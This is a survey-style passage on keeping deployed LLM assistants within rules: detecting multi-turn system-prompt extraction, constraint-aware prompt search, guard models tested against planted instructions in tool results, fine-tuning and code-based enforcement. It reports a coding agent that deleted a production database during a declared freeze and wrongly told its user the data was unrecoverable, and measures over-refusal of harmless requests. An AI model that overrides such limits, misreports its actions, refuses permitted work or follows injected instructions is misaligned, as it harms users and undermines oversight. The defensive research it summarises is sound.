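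*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, a detector that examines users' messages instead of the model's replies. An attacker can spread an attempt to extract the system prompt over several messages that each seem innocent, so AdvGuard compares every new message with the earlier ones in the session. It caught between 91% and 100% of attacks in mixed traffic. Against two automated attackers that adapted to the replies, it limited exact recovery of the prompt to at most 1% and recovery of fragments to at most 9%.

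AdvGuard also flagged up to 3.4% of harmless messages. If the pharmacy's assistant receives 2,000 harmless messages a day, up to 68 could be wrongly blocked. The detector covers only what users type, not attacks that arrive in documents. Nayan and colleagues designed it assuming that the model can't be relied on to keep its own prompt confidential.

The evidence supports that assumption, so secrets don't belong in a prompt. An instruction not to reveal the prompt is easy to add and may deter casually curious users. It's poor protection for a database password or another customer's details, because a single leak does harm that the deployer can't undo. Rules that shape the replies have to stay in the prompt, so the pharmacy should write them as if customers and competitors will read them.

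Developers can keep most real secrets out of the system prompt. Suppose the pharmacy gives its staff a discount code. If the code is in the system prompt so that the assistant can recognise it, a persistent customer may eventually get the assistant to reveal it. The assistant could instead pass whatever the customer types to the checkout program, which checks the code and returns only "valid" or "invalid". The assistant then has no stored code to reveal, and the checkout program can limit the number of guesses.

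## Automatic search for a prompt that meets several limits

The same instruction can improve one model's output and worsen another's, so a deployer has to test the wording of any rule that stays in the prompt. A program can run these tests and write new versions of the prompt. Microsoft describes such a tool for its Copilot assistants. Without it, people have to do a lot of work to adapt the assistants' system prompts each time the underlying model changes.

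### How prompt search works

Prompt optimisation needs a starting prompt, a set of example inputs and a way to score the outputs. The program runs the frozen model on some of the examples, has a language model rewrite the prompt, and keeps the new version if it scores better. It repeats this until it has used up its budget.

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) introduced a method called APO in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*. A model describes in words why a prompt failed on certain cases, and the program uses this criticism to produce new prompts and carries several of the best into the next round. The "gradient" in the title is an analogy with the numerical gradients that guide training. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* that such methods often help, but that the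 analogy doesn't accurately explain how they behave.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also rewrites prompts from written feedback but chooses differently which ones to build on. It tries each rewrite on three cases and, if the rewrite improves on its parent, scores it on a larger validation set. A prompt remains a possible parent if it has the best score on at least one validation case and no other prompt dominates it. This keeps prompts that handle a few awkward cases well but have a mediocre average. On the PUPA privacy requests, GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's score from 80.8 to 91.9. Always building on the prompt with the best average raised it only to 85.5.

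Agrawal and colleagues also ran the search in reverse to find harmless-looking additions that would lower the score. Adding a few irrelevant facts to a prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition maths from 76% to 10%. The model mostly ended its replies with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of an answer. Few people would have predicted this from reading the prompt, which is a good reason to test prompts by measuring their results.

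### Why one score isn't enough

A pharmacy wants the most helpful assistant that stays within its safety and format limits. A search that maximises a single score, such as the average of helpfulness, safety and format, can easily fail to find it.

Suppose the pharmacy allows dosing violations in at most 2% of answers, and the search scores each prompt by its share of correct answers minus its violation rate. One prompt gets 90% right with 6% violations, and a second gets 80% right with 1%. They score 0.84 and 0.79, so the search picks the first, which breaks the 2% limit. Any weight above 2 on violations would reverse the choice, but the pharmacy can't know before the search what weight it will need.

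The prompt search for PAPILLON, the system that hides private details from a remote model, had a fixed trade-off of this kind. Li and colleagues had the program maximise

(quality − leakage + well-formedness) / 2

where well-formedness is 1 if the text sent to the remote model is a proper prompt. With proper prompts, a system that leaks every private detail and always answers well scores 0.5. So does one that leaks nothing and always answers badly.

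MOPO, which Resendiz and Klinger introduced in 2025 for text that expresses emotions, doesn't use weights. It keeps the prompts that no other prompt beats on every measure, a set known as the Pareto front. Both of the pharmacy's prompts would be on it. But MOPO doesn't use the limits to rank prompts, so every prompt on the front might break at least one of them.

### How CAPO changes the weights

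Constraint-Aware Prompt Optimization (CAPO) builds the limits into the search and adjusts the weights as it runs. Dong, Pryzant and colleagues, nearly all at Microsoft, published it in August 2026. An unrelated 2025 method by Zehle and colleagues, Cost-Aware Prompt Optimization, has the same abbreviation but aims to make the search itself cheaper.

Let *R*(*p*) be the average task quality with prompt *p*, *C*ᵢ(*p*) the average cost for rule *i*, such as its violation rate, and τᵢ the limit on that cost. The problem is to

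maximise *R*(*p*) subject to *C*ᵢ(*p*) ≤ τᵢ for every rule *i*.

A prompt that meets every limit is feasible. Dong and colleagues judge this by its measured costs on the test set.

CAPO ranks prompts by

*J*(*p*) = *R*(*p*) − Σᵢ λᵢ (*C*ᵢ(*p*) − τᵢ)

where λᵢ is the current weight of rule *i*. Exceeding a limit lowers the score, and staying below it raises the score. In the main configuration, every weight starts at 1 and a search lasts up to six rounds. Each round goes as follows:

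1. The program scores the prompts in its pool and picks four to rewrite, favouring those with a high *J*.
2. A critic model summarises where each chosen prompt failed, grouped by rule.
3. A rewriting model receives these failures and the current weights, and writes two new versions of each prompt.
4. The program tests the new versions and keeps the best six prompts overall.
5. It updates each weight using the measured cost of the best prompt.

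The update is

λᵢ ← λᵢ + β (*C*ᵢ − τᵢ)

where β, the step size, is 4. The program keeps each weight between 0 and 10. The table applies one update to the published figures for the starting prompt in the chatbot study.

| Rule | Violations | Limit | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 78.1% | 15% | 1 | 3.52 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.8% | 5% | 1 | 0.83 |
| Counting characters correctly | 3.1% | 10% | 1 | 0.72 |
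| Not refusing harmless requests | 17.2% | 12% | 1 | 1.21 |

For length, the calculation is 1 + 4 × (0.781 − 0.15) = 3.52. Each percentage point of overlong answers then lowers the score as much as losing 3.5 points of accuracy, and the rewriting model is told to prioritize length. This example uses figures from the final test only for illustration. A real update uses search cases and the best prompt found so far, which might already have fixed the length problem.

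Dong and colleagues prove a bound on how far such a search can be from the best solution. The proof treats prompts as points in a continuous space where the score is smooth and has a single peak, and it assumes that rewrites tend to raise the score. Real prompts may not meet these assumptions, so the theorem is more useful for explaining the design than for predicting the result of six rounds of rewriting.

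### The chatbot study

The chatbot had to solve school maths problems within four limits. At most 15% of its maths answers could exceed 512 characters, and it could miscount letters in at most 10% of counting questions. It had to refuse at least 95% of AdvBench's harmful requests, but no more than 12% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. Dong and colleagues don't name the chatbot's model, though they used GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 in their main tests of tool-using agents.

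CAPO(EA) is a variant in which every prompt in the pool can become a parent, whatever its score.

| Method | Maths accuracy | Too long | Safety failures | Counting errors | Over-refusal | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | – | 15% | 5% | 10% | 12% | – |
| Starting prompt | 93.0% | 78.1% | 0.8% | 3.1% | 17.2% | No |
| APO | 88.3% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 12.5% | No |
| GEPA | 92.2% | 5.5% | 0.8% | 5.5% | 15.6% | No |
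| MOPO | 89.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 13.3% | No |
| CAPO(EA) | 92.2% | 0% | 3.1% | 9.4% | 10.2% | Yes |
| CAPO | 89.8% | 0.8% | 0% | 1.5% | 7.8% | Yes |

These figures show why the weights need to change. With all four weights fixed at 1, APO's prompt ranks higher, with a *J* of 1.123 against 1.115 for CAPO(EA)'s, even though it breaks a limit. Its extra refusals are offset mainly by fewer counting errors. Raising the weight on over-refusal to 2 reverses the order, giving APO's prompt 1.118 and CAPO(EA)'s 1.133.

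The improvement in length is less impressive than it looks because the starting prompt was a general request to be helpful that never mentioned the 512-character limit. A fair baseline would have stated the limit, as CAPO's prompt does. MOPO's published prompt also omits the limit and includes an instruction to explain every step, yet MOPO's answers were almost never too long, so the published prompt may not be the one that produced the figures.

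All the methods fixed the length problem, so whether they succeeded depended on over-refusal. APO's prompt refused 16 of the 128 harmless requests, and one fewer would have made it feasible. CAPO's refused 10, down from 22 for the starting prompt. That drop is probably real, but the gap between APO and CAPO could easily be due to chance. The paper lists 1,319 maths problems, but its accuracy figures also fit a test of 128, so CAPO(EA) and the starting prompt probably differed by a single problem.

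The starting prompt already met the 5% safety limit, with one failure in 128. The prompt found by CAPO(EA) had four failures (3.1%), which is still within the limit. CAPO reduces its weight on a rule for as long as the rule is comfortably met, so the search can give up some safety in exchange for fewer refusals or better answers. A pharmacy that would be unhappy with a 3.1% failure rate would need a stricter limit.

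The safety figures also come from AdvBench, a fixed list of direct requests, some of which the search may have used. Nobody rephrased a request after a refusal or studied the finished prompt for weaknesses. CAPO reduced over-refusal with a prompt that tells the model to avoid generic refusals and to answer fictional and hypothetical requests with concrete examples, as long as these can't be used to cause harm. Jailbreaks often present a harmful request as fiction, so the new wording could have made the assistant easier to jailbreak, and AdvBench can't show whether it did.

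Deployers often add a rule to a prompt that already works, and CAPO can handle this. In another chatbot run, Dong and colleagues started with the safety and counting rules, then added the length rule after six rounds at an initial weight of zero. The weight rose until the overlong answers disappeared, and accuracy recovered over the same rounds.

### The privacy study

The other assistant study combined PUPA with IFBench, the test of unfamiliar format requirements. The search maximised a score on PUPA while keeping violations of IFBench's instructions at or below 60%. Dong and colleagues don't name the model here either.

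| Method | PUPA score | Instruction violations | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | – | 60% | – |
| Starting prompt | 46.1 | 62.0% | No |
| APO | 77.1 | 59.5% | Yes |
| GEPA | 83.3 | 68.0% | No |
| MOPO | 78.1 | 60.7% | No |
| CAPO(EA) | 78.9 | 55.6% | Yes |
| CAPO | 78.2 | 55.6% | Yes |

None of these figures shows how much private information leaked. Dong and colleagues set no limit on leakage, though a search for a prompt that enforces a privacy rule should include one. They describe the PUPA score only as overall task quality. It may combine quality with leakage, as it does in the GEPA paper, but a combined score isn't enough to judge privacy. If it were a plain average of quality and the share of details kept private, 78.9 could mean 58% quality with no leaks, or perfect quality with 42% of the details leaked.

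The starting prompt was again a general request to be helpful and did not mention removing personal details. CAPO's prompt instructs the model to take out names, locations and contact details and to write a neutral request for a remote model. A competent person would have written a similar prompt, so the rise from 46.1 to 78.9 reflects the value of explaining the task more than that of the search. The three feasible prompts score within two points of each other.

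A limit of 60% would also be useless for most products. The pharmacy's website, for example, can't use an assistant that breaks its format in more than half its replies. IFBench is deliberately hard, and GPT-4.1 Mini scored only 56% on it even when Agrawal and colleagues optimised prompts for that test alone. The violation rate fell by 6.4 percentage points, from 62.0% with the starting prompt to 55.6% with CAPO's. With 128 cases, the standard error of that difference is about six points if the two prompts' failures are unrelated, so the model may follow instructions equally well with either prompt.

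### Agents with tools

The strongest evidence for CAPO comes from tests on customer-service agents for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The search maximised completed tasks while limiting transfers to human staff, unnecessary tool calls and the length of the system prompt. CAPO found a prompt that met every limit in all six combinations of company and model. The starting prompt, APO and GEPA each did so in one combination, and MOPO in none. In Dong and colleagues' results for the airline with GPT-5.1, accuracy fell from 55% with the starting prompt to 45% with CAPO's best prompt within the limits, although they write that CAPO at least matched the starting prompt's accuracy every time. The tests had only 20 to 40 tasks each, and some prompts only just met a limit, such as one with 104.9% extra tool calls against a limit of 105%.

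The researchers checked whether simpler methods would do as well. One stated the limits but didn't adjust any weights. Another generated 16 prompts without learning from their results, and a third created new prompts from old ones using a fixed score. The table shows the results for the airline with GPT-5-mini.

| Method | Tasks completed | Transfers per 100 conversations | Extra tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
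| Limit | – | 35 | 105% |
| Limits stated | 25% | 15 | 206.6% |
| 16 prompts at once | 50% | 15 | 127.9% |
| Evolutionary search | 45% | 30 | 119.7% |
| CAPO | 45% | 5 | 104.9% |

Stating the limits reduced transfers but roughly doubled the extra tool calls, perhaps because the agent tried harder to solve problems alone. It also failed for the shop and the telecoms company. Telling an assistant about a limit may still help in other cases. The researchers say that they showed the limits to the optimiser in this test, and they ran it only on these agents. A limit on average tool use is also much harder for an agent to act on than a rule to keep each answer under 512 characters.

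The method is sensitive to its settings. Of four step sizes, only β = 4 produced feasible prompts for both the airline and the telecoms company. When the researchers cut the airline's limit on extra tool calls to 50%, the weight reached its maximum of 10 and still no prompt met the limit. The search then returned the highest-scoring prompt, with which the assistant made 92% extra tool calls and transferred customers 95 times per 100 conversations. A deployer therefore has to check whether the returned prompt is feasible.

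Measurement errors can also mislead the search. When the researchers added large random errors to the estimates that the search compares with the limits, the prompts for the airline and the telecoms company broke at least one limit. A biased judge could also cause problems. In the earlier example, false alarms raised the share of answers flagged by the pharmacy's judge to 5.85%, when only 1% broke the dosing rule. With a limit of 2%, the weight on the dosing rule would rise by about 0.15 each round, and the search would keep making the assistant more cautious about dosing even though it was already within the limit.

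### Training the rewriting model

CAPO's rewriting model doesn't learn from one search to the next. In a variant called DCAPO, Dong and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, to do the rewriting. They fine-tuned it on successful edits from CAPO, then used reinforcement learning to reward rewrites that gave the agent a higher *J*. The agent's weights stayed frozen, so the method could also work when the agent is a closed model.

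DCAPO found feasible prompts for all three companies, with both Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B as the agent. When the rewriting model made two successive edits, the share of tasks Qwen3 8B completed rose from 0% to 30% for the airline, from 25% to 30% for the shop and from 5% to 15% for the telecoms company. For the airline with GPT-5-mini, DCAPO matched CAPO's task completion with fewer tool calls.

A rewriting model trained on the telecoms tasks reduced extra tool calls for the shop and the airline, but not enough to meet either limit. It cut the shop's from 84% to 67% in one attempt, against a limit of 60%, and the airline's from 329% to 220%, against a limit of 200%. A deployer with a single assistant would probably have to train the rewriting model on that assistant's tasks, which removes much of the convenience of leaving the main model unchanged.

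### What a search costs

CAPO works without fine-tuning but needs hundreds of cases that a program or a judge can score. The privacy study used 400 PUPA requests and 200 IFBench prompts for the search, and another 128 of each for the final test. Unlike training data, these cases don't all need a reference answer, but someone has to write them and decide what counts as a violation.

Six rounds with eight rewrites each produce 48 new prompts. If the pharmacy tested each of them, and the starting prompt, on 100 ordinary questions and 100 cases for each of its three rules, it would need

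49 × 400 = 19,600

replies, plus the judge's calls and any repeated tests. With a cheap model this is affordable. Agrawal and colleagues spent $86 on GEPA's searches for six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini.

A deployer might save money by searching with a small model and using the resulting prompt on a larger one. Prompts that GEPA developed on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's PUPA score from 78.6 to 90.1, compared with 94.5 for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. But those were average scores, and a prompt that barely meets its limits on one model could easily violate them on another.

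### Whether the limits hold on new cases

A search tends to find prompts that suit its own examples. *TextReg* (2026) notes that such prompts often grow longer and accumulate narrow instructions from particular cases, and may do worse on related but harder tasks. CAPO's limit on prompt length may help against this in the agent tests, although the airline prompt for GPT-5-mini still grew from about 300 characters to 4,984. When Dong and colleagues set nine limits for the airline instead of three, violations of the rules on tool use and wordiness persisted and differed more between the search cases and the test cases.

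The measured gain depends on how carefully researchers separate the examples used to search for a prompt from those used to test it. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), a search that received the test examples as feedback reached 95.3% accuracy on them, compared with 73.4% when it didn't. Even when the sets are separate, the gain is usually smaller on the test examples than on the search examples. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used only 24 tasks to choose its best prompt. On 500 tasks about other topics, the score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the 24 tasks.

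A deployer can demand statistical evidence before accepting a prompt. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for a prompt for a guard model, which decides whether to block a message. The program maximises the share of harmless messages that pass, but it accepts a prompt only if an upper confidence bound on the share of missed attacks is within a set limit. The bound is the highest true miss rate at which observing so few misses would still be reasonably likely.

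With a bound of this kind at 95% confidence, CAPO's chatbot prompt would meet the safety limit but fail the 12% limit on over-refusal, because ten refusals in 128 are compatible with a true rate as high as about 13%. CAPO(EA) would fail the safety limit, because four failures in 128 are compatible with a rate as high as about 7%.

The bound has to be stricter when the program tests several prompts on the same cases, since one of them may do well by luck. If a prompt misses none of *m* attacks, *N* is the number of prompts tested and δ is the accepted chance of a wrong approval, the bound is

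1 − (δ/*N*)^(1/*m*)

With 20 prompts and a δ of 10%, zero misses in 128 attacks shows only that a prompt's miss rate is below about 4%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 530 attacks without a miss.

Jawad and colleagues test two search procedures. The first generates 20 prompts and then checks them all. It failed to find an acceptable prompt in four of 12 settings. The second, CRISP, uses the results of each check to guide the next rewrite and succeeded in all 12. CRISP reveals only limited information about each result, to keep the search from adapting to the reserved cases. The table shows results for BIPIA, a set of harmless texts, some with planted instructions, using GPT-5.4 mini as the guard.

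| Prompt | Attacks missed | Harmless texts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised | 38% | 93% |
| GEPA | 40% | 95% |
| CRISP, limit 30% | 18% | 89% |
| CRISP, limit 20% | 14% | 85% |
| CRISP, limit 10% | 1% | 78% |

GEPA improved the pass rate but missed slightly more attacks than the unoptimised prompt, which can happen when a search aims for the best average. CRISP met every limit on new cases. However, a guard that misses 10% of attacks is still weak protection, and the strictest prompt blocked more than a fifth of the harmless texts.

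The guarantee applies to attacks that resemble those in the sample. It doesn't cover an attacker who keeps trying, so Jawad and colleagues tested that case separately, with the older GPT-4o mini as the guard. GEPA's prompt let through 80% of attacks within 100 attempts, while CRISP's strictest prompt let through at most 7%. But with that guard, CRISP's prompt had passed only 58% of the harmless texts, compared with 90% for GEPA's, so some of its resistance probably came from blocking so many texts.

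## Prompting compared with fine-tuning and external checks

Even a prompt found through a good search works only if the model follows it. A deployer can also fine-tune the model, or check its output before it affects people or other systems.

| Measure | What it needs | What it adds | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Weights or a fine-tuning service, and many examples | Behaviour that doesn't depend on a long prompt | The model applies what it learned in the wrong places |
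| A second model as checker | Written rules and an extra model call per check | A separate judgement of each reply or action | It misses violations and blocks legitimate requests |
| A trained guard | Labelled examples of violations and of compliance | A small model that checks better than it would untrained | It does worse in settings unlike its training |
| Code that blocks an action | A precise rule, and a point every action must pass through | A guarantee for the cases it covers | It lacks the information the rule depends on, or blocks too much |

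### A prompt and fine-tuning on the same model

*PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) compared a system prompt with fine-tuning on one open model, Qwen3.5 27B. The goal was for the model to give supportive refusals to requests about suicide, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons and violence. Each reply was to contain a kind refusal, a calming or self-help step, a referral to outside help and a short closing.

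The detailed prompt described this structure and gave helplines and examples for each subject. The basic prompt only told the model to be a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning used 7,019 requests paired with suitable replies.

| Measure | Basic prompt | Detailed prompt | Fine-tuned, basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused requests on the five subjects | 90.6% | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Referred the user to outside help | 64.8% | 95.2% | 99.8% |
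| Relevance of the reply, from 1 to 5 | 3.90 | 4.52 | 3.37 |
| Fulfilled harmful requests in SORRY-Bench | 13.2% | 13.6% | 0.0% |
| Refused unsafe XSTest prompts | 63.0% | 78.5% | 15.0% |
| Refused safe XSTest prompts | 12.4% | 24.0% | 4.8% |

The fine-tuned model followed the structure almost every time, but its replies often didn't fit the request. It treated some factual questions as crises and some victims or witnesses as people planning harm. Barmina and colleagues wrote only 14 replies and matched each to hundreds of requests, so the model learned a template, which probably explains much of the poor fit. More varied replies might have produced a better model but would have required more writing.

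The fine-tuned model fulfilled none of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, which cover 44 categories, but refused only 15.0% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. A deployer who ran only SORRY-Bench would have thought the model almost perfectly safe. Barmina and colleagues attribute the XSTest result to subjects missing from the training data. But SORRY-Bench also goes well beyond the five subjects in that data, so this can't be the whole explanation. Different judge models scored the two tests, which may account for part of the gap.

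The detailed prompt also nearly doubled refusals of safe XSTest prompts and lowered the model's score on a test of common sense by five percentage points. Fine-tuning left that score unchanged but lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by four points.

Unlike training in a particular rule, training a model to follow system prompts in general, as Mu and colleagues did, lets the deployer change the rules later by editing the prompt.

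### A second model that reads the rules

*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) puts a second model between a customer-service agent and its tools. Whenever the agent tries to change something, such as a booking, the second model receives the company's policy, the conversation so far and a checklist for that tool. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then either allows the action or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing. Actions that only look something up are not checked.

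The agent attempted each of 50 airline tasks four times, and a task counted as a success only if all four runs succeeded. The agent always had the policy in its system prompt, and the checker was the same model as the agent. The tests also included ToolGuard, which turns the policy into code that checks the details of each action but not the conversation.

| Agent | Prompt alone | With ToolGuard | With a second model |
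|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

A gain of 12 points is only six tasks, and not every agent's gain was clearly more than chance, but the three gains together support a real improvement. The improvement came mostly from the 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse the customer's request. With the second model, all three agents handled all of these correctly in all four runs, whereas GPT 5.4 had scored 75% on them with the prompt alone. On tasks for a shop and a telecoms company, the overall gain was less than one point.

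When GPT 5.4 reviewed its own pending actions, using the same policy and checklist, its score rose only from 46% to 50%. When a separate call to the same model reviewed them, the score reached 58%. The difference is just four tasks, but it suggests that a separate check can help even when the checker is no more capable than the agent.

Kang and colleagues also ran a small prompt injection test in which the results of two look-ups included a planted note saying the action was already approved. In 96 runs of tasks the agent should have refused, 11 changes went through with the prompt alone and two with the second model. Neither of those two followed the planted note.

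This is weak evidence about injection. GPT 5.4 had failed six of the 24 tasks at least once without any attack, and it failed eight with the planted note, so many of the 11 changes may have been ordinary mistakes. The note was also a single fixed text, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who could adapt it.

In tasks that required a change, the check made conversations about 10% to 20% longer, depending on the agent. A cheaper checker, GPT 5.4 mini, still raised GPT 5.4's score to 52%. But the checker examines only actions, so an agent could promise a customer a refund without triggering the check. The pharmacy's dosing rule concerns what the assistant writes, so a checker would have to read its replies too.

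### The checker has a prompt too

A second model gets its rules from a prompt, so it can misread them just as the assistant can. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot. Each conversation came with three policies, and models had to list every rule the chatbot had broken. The simplest policies had about 16 independent rules. The next had about 29, including exceptions and conditions. The hardest had about 33 and used an invented framework with unfamiliar terms.

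GPT-5.5, the best model overall, listed exactly the right rules in 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9% of cases across the three groups of policies. A single wrong rule makes the whole answer count as wrong. If errors on separate rules are independent, these scores correspond to judging each rule correctly about 96% of the time for the first two groups and 94% for the hardest. The longer policies alone could explain the fall from 54.0% to 35.3%, though in the second group exceptions became the largest source of errors for most models.

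A checker that is 96% accurate on each of three rules would judge all three correctly for about 89% of replies. Ordinary pharmacy conversations should be easier to judge than these, in which the chatbot broke about six rules on average. Some of the checker's apparent errors may also be mistakes in the reference answers, since experts who reviewed a sample agreed with only a little over 90% of them.

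Models often matched words in a conversation without checking who had said them or whether the chatbot had rejected the idea. A pharmacy checker with this weakness might block "don't take a fourth tablet" because it contains "take a fourth tablet". Models also applied exceptions too readily. If the pharmacy lets the assistant repeat the dose on a customer's own prescription, the checker might also let it repeat the dose on a friend's.

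Asking about one rule at a time raised scores but required a separate call for each rule. On the policies with exceptions, GPT-5.5's score rose from 35.3% to 51.5%. The score of GPT-OSS-Safeguard 120B, an open model made for checking custom policies, rose from 2.0% to 42.3%.

Someone also has to write the checker's rules. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) had models extract them from the design documents of two company assistants, one for personnel questions and one for computer security. Their software turned the extracted rules into one prompt for checking users' messages and another for checking replies. Security engineers then approved the prompts, rejected them or asked for changes.

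The best model found 53% of the personnel rules that engineers had identified, but only 19% of the security rules. With the finished prompts, GPT-4o correctly classified 68% to 73% of test messages and replies. Each accuracy figure is based on about 100 examples, so its standard error is four to five percentage points. GPT-4o is also an old model.

Kholkar and Ahuja consider this accuracy useful for a first line of defence that refers doubtful cases to people. But if the checker were wrong as often about harmless messages, the pharmacy would have to handle more than a quarter of its ordinary enquiries by hand.

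### A trained guard

A deployer can train the checker and leave the assistant's weights unchanged, as Shang and colleagues did with their Claude Sonnet 5 agent. Their tests covered ten kinds of rule, such as limiting amounts, forbidding certain hours and restricting access to a customer's own records. Every violation misused a permitted tool, for example by transferring more than the allowed amount, so the checker couldn't succeed just by blocking certain tools.

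The guard was Qwen3 14B, an open model. In each of ten rounds, an attacker model wrote new requests, the agent proposed actions, and the guard judged them. The researchers then fine-tuned the guard on violations and compliant actions in equal numbers, including cases it had misjudged. New attack strategies that worked went into an archive for later rounds.

The next table shows the share of hostile cases in which each set-up let a violation through and the share of harmless requests it wrongly rejected. "New" refers to scenario groups that were not in the training data.

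| Set-up | Violations | Wrongly rejected | Violations, new | Wrongly rejected, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the policy | 98.5% | 0.0% | 99.3% | 0.0% |
| Agent with the policy in its prompt | 14.8% | 8.8% | 13.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as checker, prompt only | 10.5% | 5.2% | 14.5% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3 14B as checker, prompt only | 19.6% | 3.6% | 17.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3 14B as checker, trained | 8.2% | 7.5% | 7.9% | 5.9% |

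In the familiar scenarios, the trained guard let through 44 of 535 hostile cases, compared with 79 for the agent with the policy in its prompt, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In the new scenarios, the guard let through 12 of 152 and the agent 20, a difference that could be due to chance.

Training had less of an advantage over Haiku, a good prompted checker. In the familiar scenarios, Haiku and the trained guard each made 84 errors in 1,070 cases. The trained guard missed fewer violations but blocked more harmless requests. In the new scenarios, the trained guard did better, making 21 errors to Haiku's 32.

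The advantage of training a guard also depends on when the guard blocks an action. Qwen3 could mark an action for verification without stopping it, and the untrained version often did this with real violations. If every marked action had been blocked, the untrained version would have missed 3.2% of violations and rejected 14.6% of harmless requests, compared with 3.0% and 12.5% for the trained version. Most of the trained version's advantage would have disappeared.

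The new scenarios were similar to the old ones, with the same rule templates and simulated world. The guard had more trouble in less similar settings. On VIOLA, a set of records of several agents working together, training cut missed violations from 27.1% to 18.8%, but the guard wrongly flagged two thirds of the compliant records, of which there were only 18. Each had about 15 actions, and one false alarm counted against the whole record, so a false-alarm rate of 7% per action would be enough to produce that result. In another simulated setting, training cut missed violations from 20.0% to 2.2% but raised wrongful blocks by about 13 percentage points.

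Shang and colleagues didn't test the guard on an agent that also had the policy in its prompt. If the agent's and the guard's errors were independent, violations would fall to about 1.2%, and the two together would reject about 16% of harmless requests. Violations would probably fall less than that, because a case that misleads the agent is also more likely to mislead the guard.

A program can check all ten kinds of rule, and the researchers used such a program to verify their training examples. They intend the guard for policies that nobody has written as code, and accept that deployers can use code checks directly where complete ones exist. They didn't compare the guard with such checks.

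### Prompts that guide and mechanisms that enforce

Baracaldo calls using a prompt to enforce a rule "Pretty Please" enforcement. Anyone can put a rule in a prompt, so every rule appears enforceable. She doesn't object to describing the rules in a prompt to guide the agent's plans, as long as the deployer doesn't rely on the description to stop a violation.

Her scheme pairs the precision of a rule with the strength of the mechanism.

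| Rule | Hard mechanism | Soft mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, such as "never write to this database" | Use it | Avoid relying on it, since it gives a false sense of security |
| Fuzzy, such as "don't flatter the user" | None available | Use it, preferably with other safeguards |

Baracaldo's main example is a coding agent that deleted a production database. Fortune (2025) reported that Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing Replit's agent in July 2025. He had declared a freeze on all changes, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. It still deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to.

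When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked, but this reply was also generated text and is poor evidence of the cause. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. An agent without access to the production database can't delete it, regardless of its prompt.

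Baracaldo recommends a design from conventional computer security. The application intercepts each action at a fixed checkpoint and passes it to a separate component, which looks up the relevant rules and allows or denies the action. Because the rules are stored outside the application, the deployer can change them without rewriting its code. The design works only if the agent cannot bypass the checkpoint.

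Systems of this kind have done well on business rules. *Before the Tool Call* reports that one such system, PCAS, raised compliance from 48% to 93% across several leading models, with no violations in the runs it monitored. The PCAS paper, now titled *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), measured about 24,000 decisions per second, so speed should rarely be an obstacle.

Blocking an action can help the agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested short programs that check an action's details and the state of the database. The programs raised task success when they blocked a change that would have corrupted the data and made the task impossible.

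### What code can't check

ToolGuard is also code, but it lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 72% to 58% because it blocked legitimate changes. Kang and colleagues found that 29 of the airline's 43 requirements depend on the conversation or on earlier look-ups. For example, the customer must explicitly confirm a booking, but the action that creates the booking looks the same whether or not the customer has confirmed it.

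They put this formally. Let *H* be the history of the conversation, *A* the proposed action, and *p*(*H*, *A*) the probability that the action complies with the policy. A check that receives only *A* can at best predict the average of *p* for that action. Its expected squared error is then higher than that of an ideal check with the full history by

E[Var(*p*(*H*, *A*) | *A*)]

If half of the identical bookings follow a confirmation and half don't, the check can only predict 0.5, and the extra error is 0.25. Better programming can't recover information the check doesn't receive. When the researchers removed the dialogue from a version of their checker, none of the 104 runs that required a change succeeded.

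A deployer can sometimes supply the missing information in a form that code can use. If the airline's website has a "confirm booking" button, the software can record the click and refuse any booking without one, so nobody has to interpret what the customer wrote. Searching the conversation for words like "yes" is less reliable. According to Kang and colleagues, the published PCAS rules for the airline use such keyword lists, which miss other ways of agreeing.

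Applying fixed rules to a question that isn't clear-cut can make results worse. In *Policy-as-Skill*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) let a program override a small model's decisions on 600 questions about company policy. The program changed 401 answers, of which 181 went from wrong to right, 137 went from right to wrong, and 83 were wrong both before and after. Accuracy at classifying risks fell from 70.7% to 47.3%.

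Accuracy on conflicts between policies rose from 40.7% to 100%, but the right answer to all 150 of those questions was to send the case to a person, so a program that always did so would also have scored 100%. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend fixed rules only where someone can state the policy precisely.

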